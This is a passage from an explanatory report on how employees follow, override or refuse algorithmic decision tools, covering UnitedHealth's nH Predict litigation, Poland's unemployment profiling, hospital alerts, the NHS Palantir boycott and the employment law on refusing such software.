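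Zara kept the recommendations optional and introduced two changes that drew managers' attention away from stock and sales and towards revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that adherence and revenue both rose. Zara had an advantage over Virginia's courts because its tool and its managers were supposed to pursue the same goal. Once managers could see how their prices affected revenue, they had less reason to override the advice. A Virginia judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence already knows that the risk is high, so showing her the reoffending figures more prominently might not change her mind.

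## What happened where staff were required to follow the tool?

Clerks in Poland's job centres overrode their software in fewer than 4 cases in 100, while doctors in the Nashville blood-clot trial rejected about three-quarters of the advice they received. Yet the Polish clerks were formally free to disagree, as were staff at a large American insurer. Hospitals whose nurses complain of having to obey alerts also describe their software as mere support. The clerks, insurance staff and nurses followed the tools because of the consequences they would face for departing from them.

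### A predicted discharge date

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, lets members get their benefits through a private insurer under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, many members move to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying. UnitedHealth has used a company called naviHealth for this work since July 2019, and bought it in 2020.

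naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, looks at a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and finds similar patients in a database of 6 million. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), it then estimates the patient's mobility, cognitive capacity, medical needs, length of stay and discharge date.

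Medicare pays for a stay if, among other things, the patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient. How quickly similar patients went home does not determine whether a patient meets these conditions. A patient whose wound becomes infected on day 12, for example, may still need that care on day 17.

The health news site STAT investigated how naviHealth used the predictions. UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told its reporters that the algorithm was only a guide. But STAT's *Denied by AI* reports that employees were under pressure to keep almost exactly to the predicted stays or be fired, and that the company's overall target was to keep stays within 1% of the projected days. In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024), STAT's Bob Herman recounts that some employees spoke of a "moral crisis" over care they thought patients were unfairly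 losing.

For one patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The target applied to the total across patients, so some could stay longer if others left early, but even then there was little room. If a team has 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, the predicted total is 1,660 days and the target allows 16.6 more. A single patient who needs twice her predicted time uses up that whole allowance, leaving no extra days for the other 99 unless some of them leave early.

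### What UnitedHealth denies

In a lawsuit named after Gene Lokken, families and former patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. UnitedHealth Group's lawyers deny this in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's progress. Coordinators may approve more days but may not refuse them.
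2. The coordinator uses nH Predict to help plan the discharge and to help choose the dates for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies. The final choice of dates is the coordinator's.
3. If the coordinator can't establish that the patient still qualifies, the case goes to a medical director, who is a physician.
4. Only medical directors can end coverage. They apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

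Even on this account, the tool can affect who loses coverage. A patient can lose coverage when somebody reviews it, so one with a short predicted stay may face that risk sooner than an equally ill patient with a long one. A coordinator with a length-of-stay target also has an easy alternative to approving days past the predicted date. She can refer the case to a doctor, so she doesn't have to deny coverage herself.

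There is some evidence that doctors used the prediction too. STAT's Ross and Herman obtained the records of a patient named Walter. Two days before she was refused payment, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate of 16.6 days to argue that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. That is one case, and her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth. The medical director may have examined her records and reached the same view without relying on the estimate.

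The lawyers add that medical directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse patients initial admission to a facility. They cite a sworn statement by Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, but the passage they cite is more limited. Druga states that naviHealth no longer uses the tool for admissions, but that from 2019 until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred an admission request to a medical director. A doctor can read a report without relying on it, though it is hard to see why staff kept producing these reports for four years if nobody used them.

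A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth points out that the investigators also examined several other tools, so the increase doesn't measure nH Predict's own effect. The increase also doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

### The Lokken case

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's insurance documents promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" will make the decisions, and the case is now about whether it kept that promise. A doctor apparently signed each refusal. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the signature wasn't really a decision, which is close to what OQ had to show about her bank in Germany. (In the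 EU, a prediction that staff had to follow this closely might itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR.)

The two sides then disputed evidence of how naviHealth treated its staff. UnitedHealth offered documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied, but resisted handing over coordinators' performance targets on the grounds that coordinators can't deny care. In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota found the coordinators' records directly relevant. It told UnitedHealth to produce documents on evaluation, pay and discipline since November 2017 for both coordinators and medical directors.

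Those documents could confirm or refute much of what STAT's sources described, but they may be incomplete. UnitedHealth told the court that its personnel records don't include managers' notes and may not include informal reprimands. The court also let the company withhold the tool's data, rules and source code. The case might therefore establish what happened to a coordinator who disagreed with a prediction, but not whether she was right.

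In May the court reset the timetable for evidence and for deciding whether the case can go ahead as a class action. On 10 August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits claims that would in effect change a price set with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected a week later, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. By then no court had ruled on whether nH Predict had replaced the doctors. The title page of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) lists estates in place of two plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and William Hull, who were listed under their own names in February.

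### Poland's three profiles

In 2014 the Polish government began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the system used 24 pieces of information. Eight came from registration, such as age, gender and disability, and the clerk collected the rest in an interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each reply to a fixed list. The list for "What is the main obstacle to returning to the job market?" had 22 answers. The software scored the answers and recommended a profile.

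| Profile | Whom it was meant for | Help available | Share of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work quickly | Job placement, with some extra services if justified | 2% |
| II | People who needed support but had good prospects | The widest range, including training and subsidised jobs | 65% |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | Very little in practice | 33% |

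The shares are early figures from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. Money was short, so no profile guaranteed a place on a programme, but the third profile ruled out nearly all programmes. The law gave people no right to learn how the software had scored them or to demand that a human reconsider the result.

Clerks were supposed to be the safeguard. They could accept a profile without explanation but had to justify changing it. Early statistics showed that clerks changed just under 1% of profiles, and later research put the figure below 4%. AlgorithmWatch says this was because clerks mostly had no time to consider each result in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

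Many of the Polish clerks followed the software despite doubting it. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Training clerks to recognise automation bias would therefore probably have achieved little. *How Context Matters*, a study of these offices, argues that researchers have concentrated too much on the mental habits that lead people to over-rely on software. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology itself also determine how well staff can oversee a tool.

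Some clerks found it easier to disagree by choosing answers that would produce the profile they wanted. In the records, this looks like perfect agreement with the software.

The scheme ended for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. The Supreme Audit Office judged it ineffective and found that it could discriminate. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. But the decisive challenge came from the Human Rights Commissioner, who objected that the government had decided for itself what data to collect. The Constitutional Tribunal agreed in 2018 that parliament should have set this out in a statute. The government could have passed one, but chose to abolish profiling by December 2019.

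### Nurses who need a reason, a doctor or some nerve

The nurse at UC Davis who was sure that a sepsis flag was wrong needed a physician's approval to override it. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, refused to give his dialysis patient the fluids that the protocol called for. According to Scientific American, his objection came across at the time as defiance, although nobody involved was acting in bad faith. The alert created urgency, the protocol turned it into an order, and Hart, who had examined the patient, had to justify himself. The hospital would not discuss the case but described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

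Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, has a milder rule. Bedside staff must assess every alert from a central monitoring team, although Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimates that about half are false. The policy is easy to defend because nobody can tell which alerts are false without checking, but the checks take time. If a unit gets 12 alerts in a shift and each takes a nurse ten minutes, the false ones take up an hour. Mitchell says the checks pull nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with its care teams and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools.

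These are individual accounts, mostly from nurses unhappy enough to talk to a reporter, so they can't show how often such conflicts occur. But the hospitals' replies don't contradict them, because nurses can still have to follow an alert in practice even if it is officially only advisory.

### The unequal cost of overriding and complying

A simple model shows how this imbalance changes decisions. Suppose an employee makes yes-or-no decisions and regards both possible mistakes, following bad advice and rejecting good advice, as equally harmful. Call that harm 1. Let q be the probability that the tool is wrong in the case before her, k the personal cost of any override (time, paperwork, an annoyed superior), and d the extra penalty if her override turns out to be a mistake. Complying costs her nothing personally, even when the tool is wrong. She will override if:

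q > (1 − q) + k + (1 − q) × d

The left side is the harm she expects from complying, and the right side is the harm and personal cost she expects from overriding. Rearranged, this becomes:

q > (1 + k + d) / (2 + d)

Suppose she now has 1,000 cases. She puts the chance that the tool is wrong at 70% in 100 of them, 90% in another 20, and 5% in the other 880. If she judges these odds correctly, the tool is wrong in 70 + 18 + 44 = 132 cases.

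| What overriding costs her | How sure she must be | Overrides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 120 | 76 |
| A short written reason (k = 0.2) | 60% | 120 | 76 |
| The same, plus discipline if she is mistaken (k = 0.2, d = 2) | 80% | 20 | 116 |
| A penalty for any departure, right or wrong (k = 1) | 100% | 0 | 132 |

The staff member has the same formal right to override the tool in every row. Having to write down a reason does no harm here, because she was sure enough to be willing to write one. The threat of discipline stops her from acting on 100 well-founded doubts, which increases wrong decisions by half.

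The Polish clerks fit roughly in the third row, because they feared trouble if somebody later questioned a change. A length-of-stay target belongs in the fourth, because a coordinator whose patient stays too long misses it whether or not the patient needed the extra days. ICE officers who ordered a release after 2017 faced a similar imbalance. All of these organisations got rid of most overrides without having to forbid them.

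Following bad advice harms patients and claimants, not the employee, so she weighs that harm only if she cares about them. Many employees do, which is presumably why some naviHealth staff spoke to reporters. But a rule that works only when staff risk their jobs will not protect many people.

### Why a near-zero override rate can't show accuracy

The tool is wrong in 132 cases in every row of the table, while the override rate falls from 12% to zero. A manager who saw only the override rate in the last row might think the tool made no mistakes.

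Poland's ministry had tuned the scoring formula to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, though the early figures differed from these targets. In 2015 it changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would move more than 10% of unemployed people to a different profile. If clerks had a settled opinion of each person, they would have objected to the old profile or the new one for everybody who moved, and the override rates under the two formulas would have added up to more than 10%. If both rates stayed below 4%, they added up to less than 8%. So unless clerks were quietly adjusting the answers, they must have accepted one profile for some people under the old formula and would have accepted a different one for the same people under the new.

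The ministry had also not checked statistically whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding a job. The formula divided people according to how the ministry wanted to spend its money, so it is hard to say what an accurate profile would have been.

Length of stay has a further problem, because enforcing a prediction can make it come true. Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days for each of 100 patients, of whom 60 need 17 days and 40 need 25. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 and everyone leaves, all 100 predictions look correct in the records. If staff can extend stays freely, the average stay is 20.2 days and the estimate is about three days too short. The tool would therefore appear most accurate where nobody could overrule it. If the shortened stays were then added to the database, they would support equally short predictions for the next patients.

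An organisation has to observe some cases in which staff didn't have to follow a tool to learn whether the tool is right. UC Davis did this with the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that alerted nurses to changes in vital signs. The hospital tried it alongside the existing monitors in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, says nurses identified the very sick patients much sooner than the device did. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage.

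### The case for compulsion

In the model, the employee judged the odds correctly. Suppose instead that she is overconfident. When she feels 70% sure that the tool is wrong, it is wrong only 30% of the time, and when she feels 90% sure, it is wrong half the time. She makes 124 wrong decisions in 1,000 if she is free to override the tool and 84 if she must follow it. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues were in this position, and a rule that discouraged overriding might have improved their decisions.

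Requiring staff to follow the tool can also be fairer than leaving them discretion. Before the Polish reform, about 90% of unemployed people belonged to a priority group, but fewer than 13% received help from an employment programme, so clerks had wide discretion over who got it. An applicant could lose out because the clerk disliked his accent, without ever knowing. If clerks must follow a published score, two people with the same circumstances get the same offer in Gdańsk and in Kraków, and anyone who gets a different one can point to the rule. In Kentucky, where judges could override the scores, they seem to have set aside lenient ones more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

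An insurer can make a similar argument. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators reviewing stays, and without a common estimate, a patient's time in rehabilitation could depend on which coordinator took the case. Congress also expected private Medicare plans to control costs, so someone has to refuse care that patients don't need.

These are good arguments for a rule, but Poland's system did not meet the conditions they depend on. The ministry kept the formula secret until campaigners won access to it in court, so for a long time applicants had no rule to point to. Clerks were bound by the score but free to interpret the replies that produced it, so a prejudiced clerk could choose the less favourable of two answers from the list. Offices also applied the system inconsistently. Many effectively left the decision to the computer, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment.

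Uniform treatment is also only as fair as the formula. A prejudiced clerk harms the people who come to one desk, but a formula that wrongly marks down single mothers harms them in almost 350 towns at once. If clerks override it in 1 case in 100, very few of those women will have the error corrected.

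## What happens when staff refuse to use the tool?

The Polish clerks and the naviHealth coordinators kept using software that many of them doubted, but other employees never open their tools. Some of them refuse for reasons that have little to do with the tool's advice, though their managers may assume that they distrust it.

| Reason for refusing | What the employee might say | What might change their mind |
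|---|---|---|
| Objection to the supplier or the purpose | "I won't help this company" | A different supplier |
| No benefit over existing methods | "My spreadsheet already does this" | Evidence that the tool does it better |
| Added work | "It takes ten minutes that I don't have" | Less typing or more staff |
| Blame without authority | "If I see the alert I'll answer for it, but I can't act on it" | The power to act |
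| Leaders who ignore the output | "Nobody upstairs reads it" | Leaders who respond to it |

A more accurate model would win over few of these people, mainly those who already have a method that works as well.

The form of a refusal affects how much the organisation learns from it. An employee who asks for other work usually explains why, but if someone just doesn't open the tool, the organisation sees only a missing login. Some people delay a rollout for months, and others enter as little data as they can. Poor data entry is the most likely of these to affect colleagues who haven't refused. Suppose ten wards feed a bed-planning tool and one of them stops recording discharges until the evening. The tool shows that ward's empty beds as full all afternoon, and patients wait in the emergency department for beds that are free.

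Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin did fieldwork in a large American police department and a criminal court for *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021). They found that police officers and court staff were slow to use predictive software and obscured the data that it or their managers relied on. Both groups feared that the software would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. Brayne and Christin conclude that such tools move discretion to places where fewer people can see it, rather than removing it. The Polish clerks had done much the same when they picked answers to get the profile they wanted.

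### The NHS data platform

The largest recent refusal is in England's National Health Service (NHS). In November 2023 NHS England, its national body, chose a group led by the American software company Palantir to supply the Federated Data Platform, under a contract worth £330 million. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) explains that the platform connects an organisation's existing records. Without it, a hospital scheduling an operation may have to search several systems to find out what the patient needs and which theatre is free. Each NHS trust, which runs one or more hospitals, has its own version of the platform and controls the data in it.

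This is a data platform, and most of it doesn't score or recommend anything. Some of its applications help staff plan discharges or fill operating theatres, but most objections are to Palantir or about whether the software is useful. Staff who refuse to use it are mostly not rejecting its advice, so it would be wrong to treat them as examples of algorithm aversion.

Palantir also works for the Israeli military and for ICE, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, has publicly backed Donald Trump's immigration crackdown. In April 2026, anonymous staff explained their refusals in the Financial Times article *NHS staff boycott Palantir’s data platform over ethical concerns*. A manager of data analysts said people were refusing to work on the software and asking for other work. They called this a "workplace adjustment", like a different desk for someone with a disability. A junior employee who formally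 refused said a team leader had promised other projects wherever possible. A senior official knew of colleagues who worked as slowly as they could when pressed to deal with Palantir.

Another official's team didn't use the platform because "it doesn't do anything new for us". The same official felt sick when logging in. Many people probably have more than one reason for not using a tool, which makes it hard to predict what would change their minds. A new supplier with identical software might satisfy this official's conscience without giving the team a reason to use it.

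These few anonymous accounts can't show how many people refused. The manager spoke of "a significant number" and of a silent majority who felt uncomfortable but wouldn't say so. TechRadar's *NHS staff push back against using 'ethically bankrupt' Palantir software* reports that the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, was also encouraging resistance.

Some analysts organised as a group called NHS Analysts Together. In openDemocracy's *We’re NHS analysts organising together against Palantir. Here’s why*, the group says it began during the procurement, when a few analysts anonymously emailed everyone in NHS England's data and analytics teams to ask what they thought of Palantir. NHS England disregarded the results because the survey was anonymous. The group went quiet, then returned in November 2025 as managers pressed more teams to move their work to the platform. It later launched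 an open letter, and Savage Minds' *The NHS and Palantir* reports that more than 100 data and technology staff signed it.

The analysts object that any improvement they make benefits a company they accuse of involvement in genocide, deportations and warfare. Palantir's Louis Mosley has said that its technology helped to locate hostages in Gaza and was not used for military targeting. The analysts also say that the software has attractive dashboards but processes data poorly, protects it inadequately and depends too much on Palantir's staff. They argue that ethics and effectiveness are inseparable, because health data is useful only if patients trust the NHS enough to let it hold complete records.

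Patients have given them some support on that point. *44,000 object to Palantir’s NHS data platform, the Guardian reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the newspaper's reporting on more than 44,000 legal objections to the platform handling people's records, which the campaign group 38 Degrees coordinated. If many of those objections succeeded, the gaps in the data would affect every hospital that used it, including those whose staff had no complaint.

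NHS England replies that suppliers work only on its instructions and can't use the data for their own purposes. That addresses privacy concerns, but not the objection of an analyst who doesn't want to improve Palantir's product. Palantir says that a lot of false information is circulating about it and that it is happy to discuss staff's concerns.

Not every manager offered staff other projects. Sheera (2026), in *NHS Staff Told ‘Stop Criticising Palantir or Lose Your Job’*, relays a Financial Times report that a senior NHS official told an analytics officer they would lose their job if they criticised the platform again. The officer knew of others who had received similar warnings. If the report is accurate, such warnings would have made refusals harder to count, because people who fear for their jobs are more likely to avoid the software quietly than to explain why.

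### Trusts that signed up and didn't start

Whole trusts also held back from using the platform. In October 2025, NHS England told trusts in its planning guidance to sign a memorandum of understanding to use it. The BMJ's *Coalition urges NHS organisations to refuse to use controversial tech giant’s software* (2026) reports that a coalition of unions and human rights, health and patient groups emailed every trust in March 2026 to urge it not to comply.

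A trust could avoid the platform without openly disobeying. Corporate Watch, a research group that opposes the contract, reports that many trusts declined the software because they considered it worse than what they already had. NHS England had assured the South Warwickshire trust that signing the memorandum didn't commit it to a timeframe. According to Savage Minds, some trusts signed and then postponed the work. Greater Manchester already had its own analytics platform, built around local needs.

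The official figures therefore need careful reading. The table pairs three of them with other evidence about use.

| Date | Official figure | Evidence about actual use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 96 trusts had signed up | 34 were actively using it |
| June 2026 | 139 trusts were live | 52 of them used no application |
| November 2026 | 137 trusts were reporting benefits | 29 listed trusts said it was not live or that they used no application |

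The 2025 figures come from NHS England's answer to a freedom of information request by Corporate Watch. *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*, in The Week, attributes the figure of 52 to a health department official cited by the London Review of Books. The 29 trusts gave their answers to Medact, a medical charity that campaigns against the contract and sent more than 100 requests. Medact shared the answers with the Guardian, and *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises them. Although Medact opposes the contract, the answers came from the trusts, which had no obvious reason to understate their use of the platform.

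Epsom and St Helier said it was "not using FDP at the moment". Mersey Care had not gone live, and Nottingham had not agreed a timeline. University Hospitals of North Midlands said the platform was not live and the trust did not intend to introduce it. A senior health official called the gap between answers like these and NHS England's list "very misleading".

NHS England says its list includes trusts that use the tools for back-office data work, not patient care. Torbay and South Devon, for example, isn't using the platform operationally, but NHS England counts it as live because the trust's systems for submitting data are in place. So part of the disagreement is about what counts as use. This explains Torbay's inclusion reasonably well, but it's hard to see how a trust that has ruled out the platform could be benefiting from it.

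If a trust never switched the platform on, its staff had no chance to refuse it, so the lack of use isn't evidence of a staff boycott. The trust may have had better software, too little time, or a board that disliked Palantir. Officials also had trouble separating these causes in June 2025, when they told the health secretary that Palantir's profile had damaged the platform's reputation but that they didn't know how much this was affecting delivery.

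### Disputed benefits and a contract until 2029

Whether patients lose anything when staff don't use the platform depends on how well it works. Palantir says that trusts using its software have recorded 117,000 additional operations. *Hospitals See ‘No Notable Improvement’ After Using Palantir Tool* (Childs, 2026) reports that NHS England credited the discharge tool with a 15% fall in delays for long-stay patients, but that the Health Foundation, a think tank, found no meaningful difference in discharge delays at trusts that used it. Both findings could be true, because NHS England's analysis covered only long stays.

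Neither the operations figure nor the 15% shows what the software caused. Both compare trusts before and after they adopted it, and a hospital that hired more surgeons in the same year would also have recorded more operations. In July 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation found that NHS England didn't have enough evidence that the platform was directly responsible for improvements. By then, NHS England had rewritten its website to say that it couldn't draw conclusions about cause and effect, according to a Register report carried by SoylentNews. The government also admitted that some trusts had capabilities the platform didn't offer.

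Some of the evidence against the platform is no better. Foxglove, a campaign group, points out that nearly a third of trusts using the theatre scheduling tool performed fewer procedures afterwards, but this is another before-and-after comparison. Good Law Project's *Palantir software is 10 times slower than NHS tools* (2026) cites leaked NHS documents, but the group wants Palantir removed. Slow software could also still be useful if it connected records that nothing else did. The analysts' doubts about the benefits were reasonable on this evidence, but it doesn't show that the platform is useless.

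On 16 November 2026 James Frith, the minister for health innovation, told Parliament that the Palantir contract would run until March 2029, although the government could have ended it in March 2027. A new tender will open in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*. Frith said he wanted more choice and less dependence on a single supplier. According to AGI's *Perché la sanità britannica chiuderà il contratto con Palantir* (2026), he denied that the politics of Palantir's executives, the countries it works in or its other clients had influenced the decision. He didn't say whether the company could bid again.

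Palantir called the two-year contract extension good news for patients. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, written for Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) credits pressure from campaigners, MPs and NHS staff for the new tender but objects to ministers extending the contract. Staff refusals may have contributed to that pressure, but two parliamentary committees had also recommended against an extension, so nobody can say how much.

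An analyst who objects to Palantir will therefore face the same choice until at least 2029. Someone who objects that the software doesn't help may get an answer sooner, because the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, plans to report on the rollout and its costs this winter. Imperial College London is evaluating the clinical results, but its final report isn't due until 2029, probably too late to influence most of the tender.

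### Tools that staff quietly stop using

Staff usually abandon a tool without writing an open letter. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has a model that uses health records to score patients' risk of returning unexpectedly after discharge. Case managers can arrange more follow-up care for patients with high scores. Use of the score rose and then declined. *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes how researchers brought clinicians, case managers and other staff together to work out why.

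Duke trained staff to use the score partly because Medicare's administrators fine hospitals with too many readmissions. As readmissions became a less pressing problem, management attention and training faded, and new staff knew less about the tool. The researchers call this a balancing loop, in which success reduces the effort that produced it. The pandemic also brought more urgent work. Visible benefits could have kept staff interested, but readmissions are too infrequent for them to see much difference.

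Suppose a case manager has 20 high-risk patients a month, of whom 5 would normally be readmitted. If the score helps her prevent one in five of those readmissions, 4 return instead. But the number would vary by about 2 from month to month by chance, so she can't tell from her own patients that the tool works. The hospital could tell by combining several years of results from many case managers, if it had a comparison group.

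The researchers also built a simulation that lets a hospital explore what might happen if it cut training or if competing priorities grew. The simulation makes their explanation coherent, but it doesn't measure how much each cause contributed at Duke. Declining use also doesn't show that patients did worse.

Extra work was a larger part of the problem with kidney alerts in England. From 2015, every acute NHS hospital had to use software that checks blood test results for sudden kidney damage. In *Dismembering organisation*, Bailey, Pierides and colleagues (2020) studied its introduction at two hospitals through 37 days of observation and 49 interviews.

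The software compares a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product, with an earlier reading. It can raise false alarms, miss real cases, or have no earlier reading to use. One of the hospitals connected the software to its electronic records, which prompted staff to confirm each alert and work through a list of checks. Its acute assessment unit did about 200 blood tests a day, from which the hospital expected around 40 possible cases. Nobody was specifically assigned to find cases the software had missed or to search for old test results. The hospital relied on ward staff to raise such cases at twice-daily meetings, and it often struggled to find someone with the time and knowledge to lead the meetings.

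The other hospital hired two specialist nurses, who checked every alert, told the ward which ones were real, and judged whether a missing test result was worth chasing. The hospital also tuned its own version of the software to miss nobody, which produced more false alarms for the nurses to reject. Employing the nurses costs two salaries, but the hospital can see how much work the tool creates and who is doing it.

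Bailey and colleagues don't report that staff at either hospital abandoned the alerts, though they cite a 2016 study in which irritated clinicians found ways to bypass them. Their account does show why staff might want to avoid the alerts. The electronic record timestamped each prompt and response, so a later inquiry could reconstruct what a nurse did and when, but not the unrecorded work of noticing what the software had missed. A nurse could therefore look slow because she had spent the time on a patient who never triggered an alert.

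The clearest figures on abandonment come from TRICORDER, a British trial of a stethoscope with AI software that looks for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and heart valve disease in a 15-second recording. The trial randomised 205 general practices, 96 of which received the device. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* summarises the results, which appeared in The Lancet in 2026. After a year, practices with the stethoscope had not detected significantly more disease than those without it.

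Nearly 40% of the practices had stopped using the device by the twelfth month, although the researchers had trained 972 staff and the device was free. Five practices made 34% of all the recordings, about nine times as many each on average as the other 91. Clinicians complained most often that the device didn't fit the way they worked. They had to type the results into the patient's record by hand, and sometimes struggled to get a clean recording. They ranked a connection to the electronic record above being paid as a way to increase use. Pillay contrasts this with EAGLE, an American trial where uptake was almost complete and the software put its result into heart-tracing reports and sent an automatic alert.

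Heart failure was detected 2.33 times as often, and atrial fibrillation 3.45 times as often, in patients whom clinicians examined with the stethoscope as in similar patients on whom it wasn't used. Pillay concludes that the technology works and that the problem lies almost entirely in how practices used it. That may be right, but doctors are more likely to use the stethoscope when a patient has symptoms of heart failure, such as breathlessness. Matching patients on their records can't fully correct for what the doctor noticed in the room, so some of the difference probably reflects whom doctors chose to examine with it.

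Low use could also have hidden a real benefit, as low adherence can. If clinicians used the device on 1 patient in 50 and it doubled detection in those patients, total detection would rise by only 2%, assuming they were otherwise typical.

### What can happen to someone who refuses

Some companies that sell AI describe refusal as sabotage. Writer, which sells generative AI to businesses, surveyed 1,200 employees in Britain, the rest of Europe and the US with the research firm Workplace Intelligence, and reported that 29% had sabotaged their employer's AI plans. According to ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts*, this included opting out of training, ignoring guidelines and refusing to use a tool, as well as putting company data into unapproved software and tampering with performance figures. A vendor has an interest in describing reluctant users this way, and the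 total doesn't show how many people did anything destructive. The most common reason people gave was that they didn't want AI to replace them (30%), and 20% said the tools added to their work.

An employer can often discipline someone for refusing to use the tool. In Britain, employees must follow lawful and reasonable instructions, and an instruction to use approved software normally qualifies. The employer still needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss an employee who is protected against unfair dismissal. A tribunal would probably be more sympathetic to someone who had explained their objection and offered to do other work than to someone who had secretly worked slowly.

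The "workplace adjustment" that NHS analysts asked for has a weaker legal basis than the term suggests, because the Equality Act 2010 requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people but not for people with ethical objections. The Act does protect people from discrimination over serious philosophical beliefs. An analyst might therefore argue that requiring everyone to use Palantir's software puts people with her beliefs at a disadvantage, and the NHS could answer that the rule was a proportionate way to run a health service. Whistleblowing law might protect an analyst who reported a specific security failure to the right person, but it wouldn't normally protect her for refusing to do the work.

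Staff who refuse as a group can also lose pay. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), council staff in an industrial dispute did their normal work except for answering councillors' enquiries, which amounted to a few hours over five weeks. The council had warned them that it would not accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal held that it owed them no pay for the period. British unions must hold a ballot before industrial action, and the dispute must be mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or duties. An objection to a supplier's military contracts would probably not qualify.

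American law protects collective complaints more readily than collective refusal. The National Labor Relations Act covers most private-sector employees who act together over working conditions, even if they have no union. Nurses who together tell managers that false alerts take up an hour of each shift are probably protected. If they stay at work on full pay but stop answering the alerts, they probably aren't, because the Act generally doesn't protect people who refuse only part of their job. The Act also excludes supervisors, and in *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006) the board that enforces it decided that some permanent charge nurses were supervisors. The nurse best placed to object to a staffing tool may therefore have the least protection.

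A union contract can add protection, usually by allowing discipline only for just cause and letting the union take a dispute to an independent arbitrator. Arbitrators generally expect employees to follow an order they dispute and complain afterwards, unless the order is unlawful or dangerous. A nurse who refuses after finding a dialysis catheter is therefore in a much stronger position than one who refuses because the software is annoying. The nurses who won a memo about hours of care have a written promise to cite, but the same promise in their contract would be easier to enforce.

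In Germany, employees can object through an elected works council, which must agree before an employer introduces software that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A tool that logs each person's overrides would usually need the council's agreement, even if the employer bought it for another purpose. But in 2024 Hamburg's labour court declined to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, because they used private accounts that the employer couldn't access.

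The EU's Platform Work Directive contains the most direct protection for people who disagree with software. It requires companies such as food delivery and ride-hailing apps to have enough competent staff to oversee their automated decisions, and to give those staff the authority to override the decisions. The companies may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these staff for doing that job. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

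That ban would remove the penalties that discouraged the Polish clerks from overriding their software, but only for designated overseers at platform companies. It doesn't cover a hospital nurse, or anyone who never opens the system. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to give overseers authority, but it doesn't ban punishing them for exercising that authority.

### When refusal changes a decision

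When an employee refuses to use the tool, what happens to her depends largely on whether she is required to use it. Whether her refusal affects patients or claimants depends on what the organisation does with the tool's advice.

| | Decision-makers give the advice weight | Decision-makers give the advice no weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff must use the tool** | Refusal can change decisions, for better or worse, and staff risk discipline | Refusal changes no decision, but it saves work, leaves a gap in the records and still risks discipline |
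| **Staff may choose** | Refusal can change decisions, and staff may have to defend their own judgement | Refusal changes no decision, and the tool may fall out of use without anyone noticing |

Suppose a hospital's software flags ten patients a week whose wards need an extra nurse, and in four of those cases managers send a nurse they otherwise wouldn't have sent. If the charge nurse stops reading the list, those four wards go without the extra nurse. But if managers turn down every request, nobody's care changes when she stops reading it.

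Disputes can arise even over a tool in the top right of the table, where staff must use it but nobody acts on its advice. One reason is the work it takes. If nurses spend four minutes entering data on each of 30 patients twice a day, the ward loses four hours of nursing time daily. When the advice is ignored, patients might be better off if the nurses refused to use the tool.

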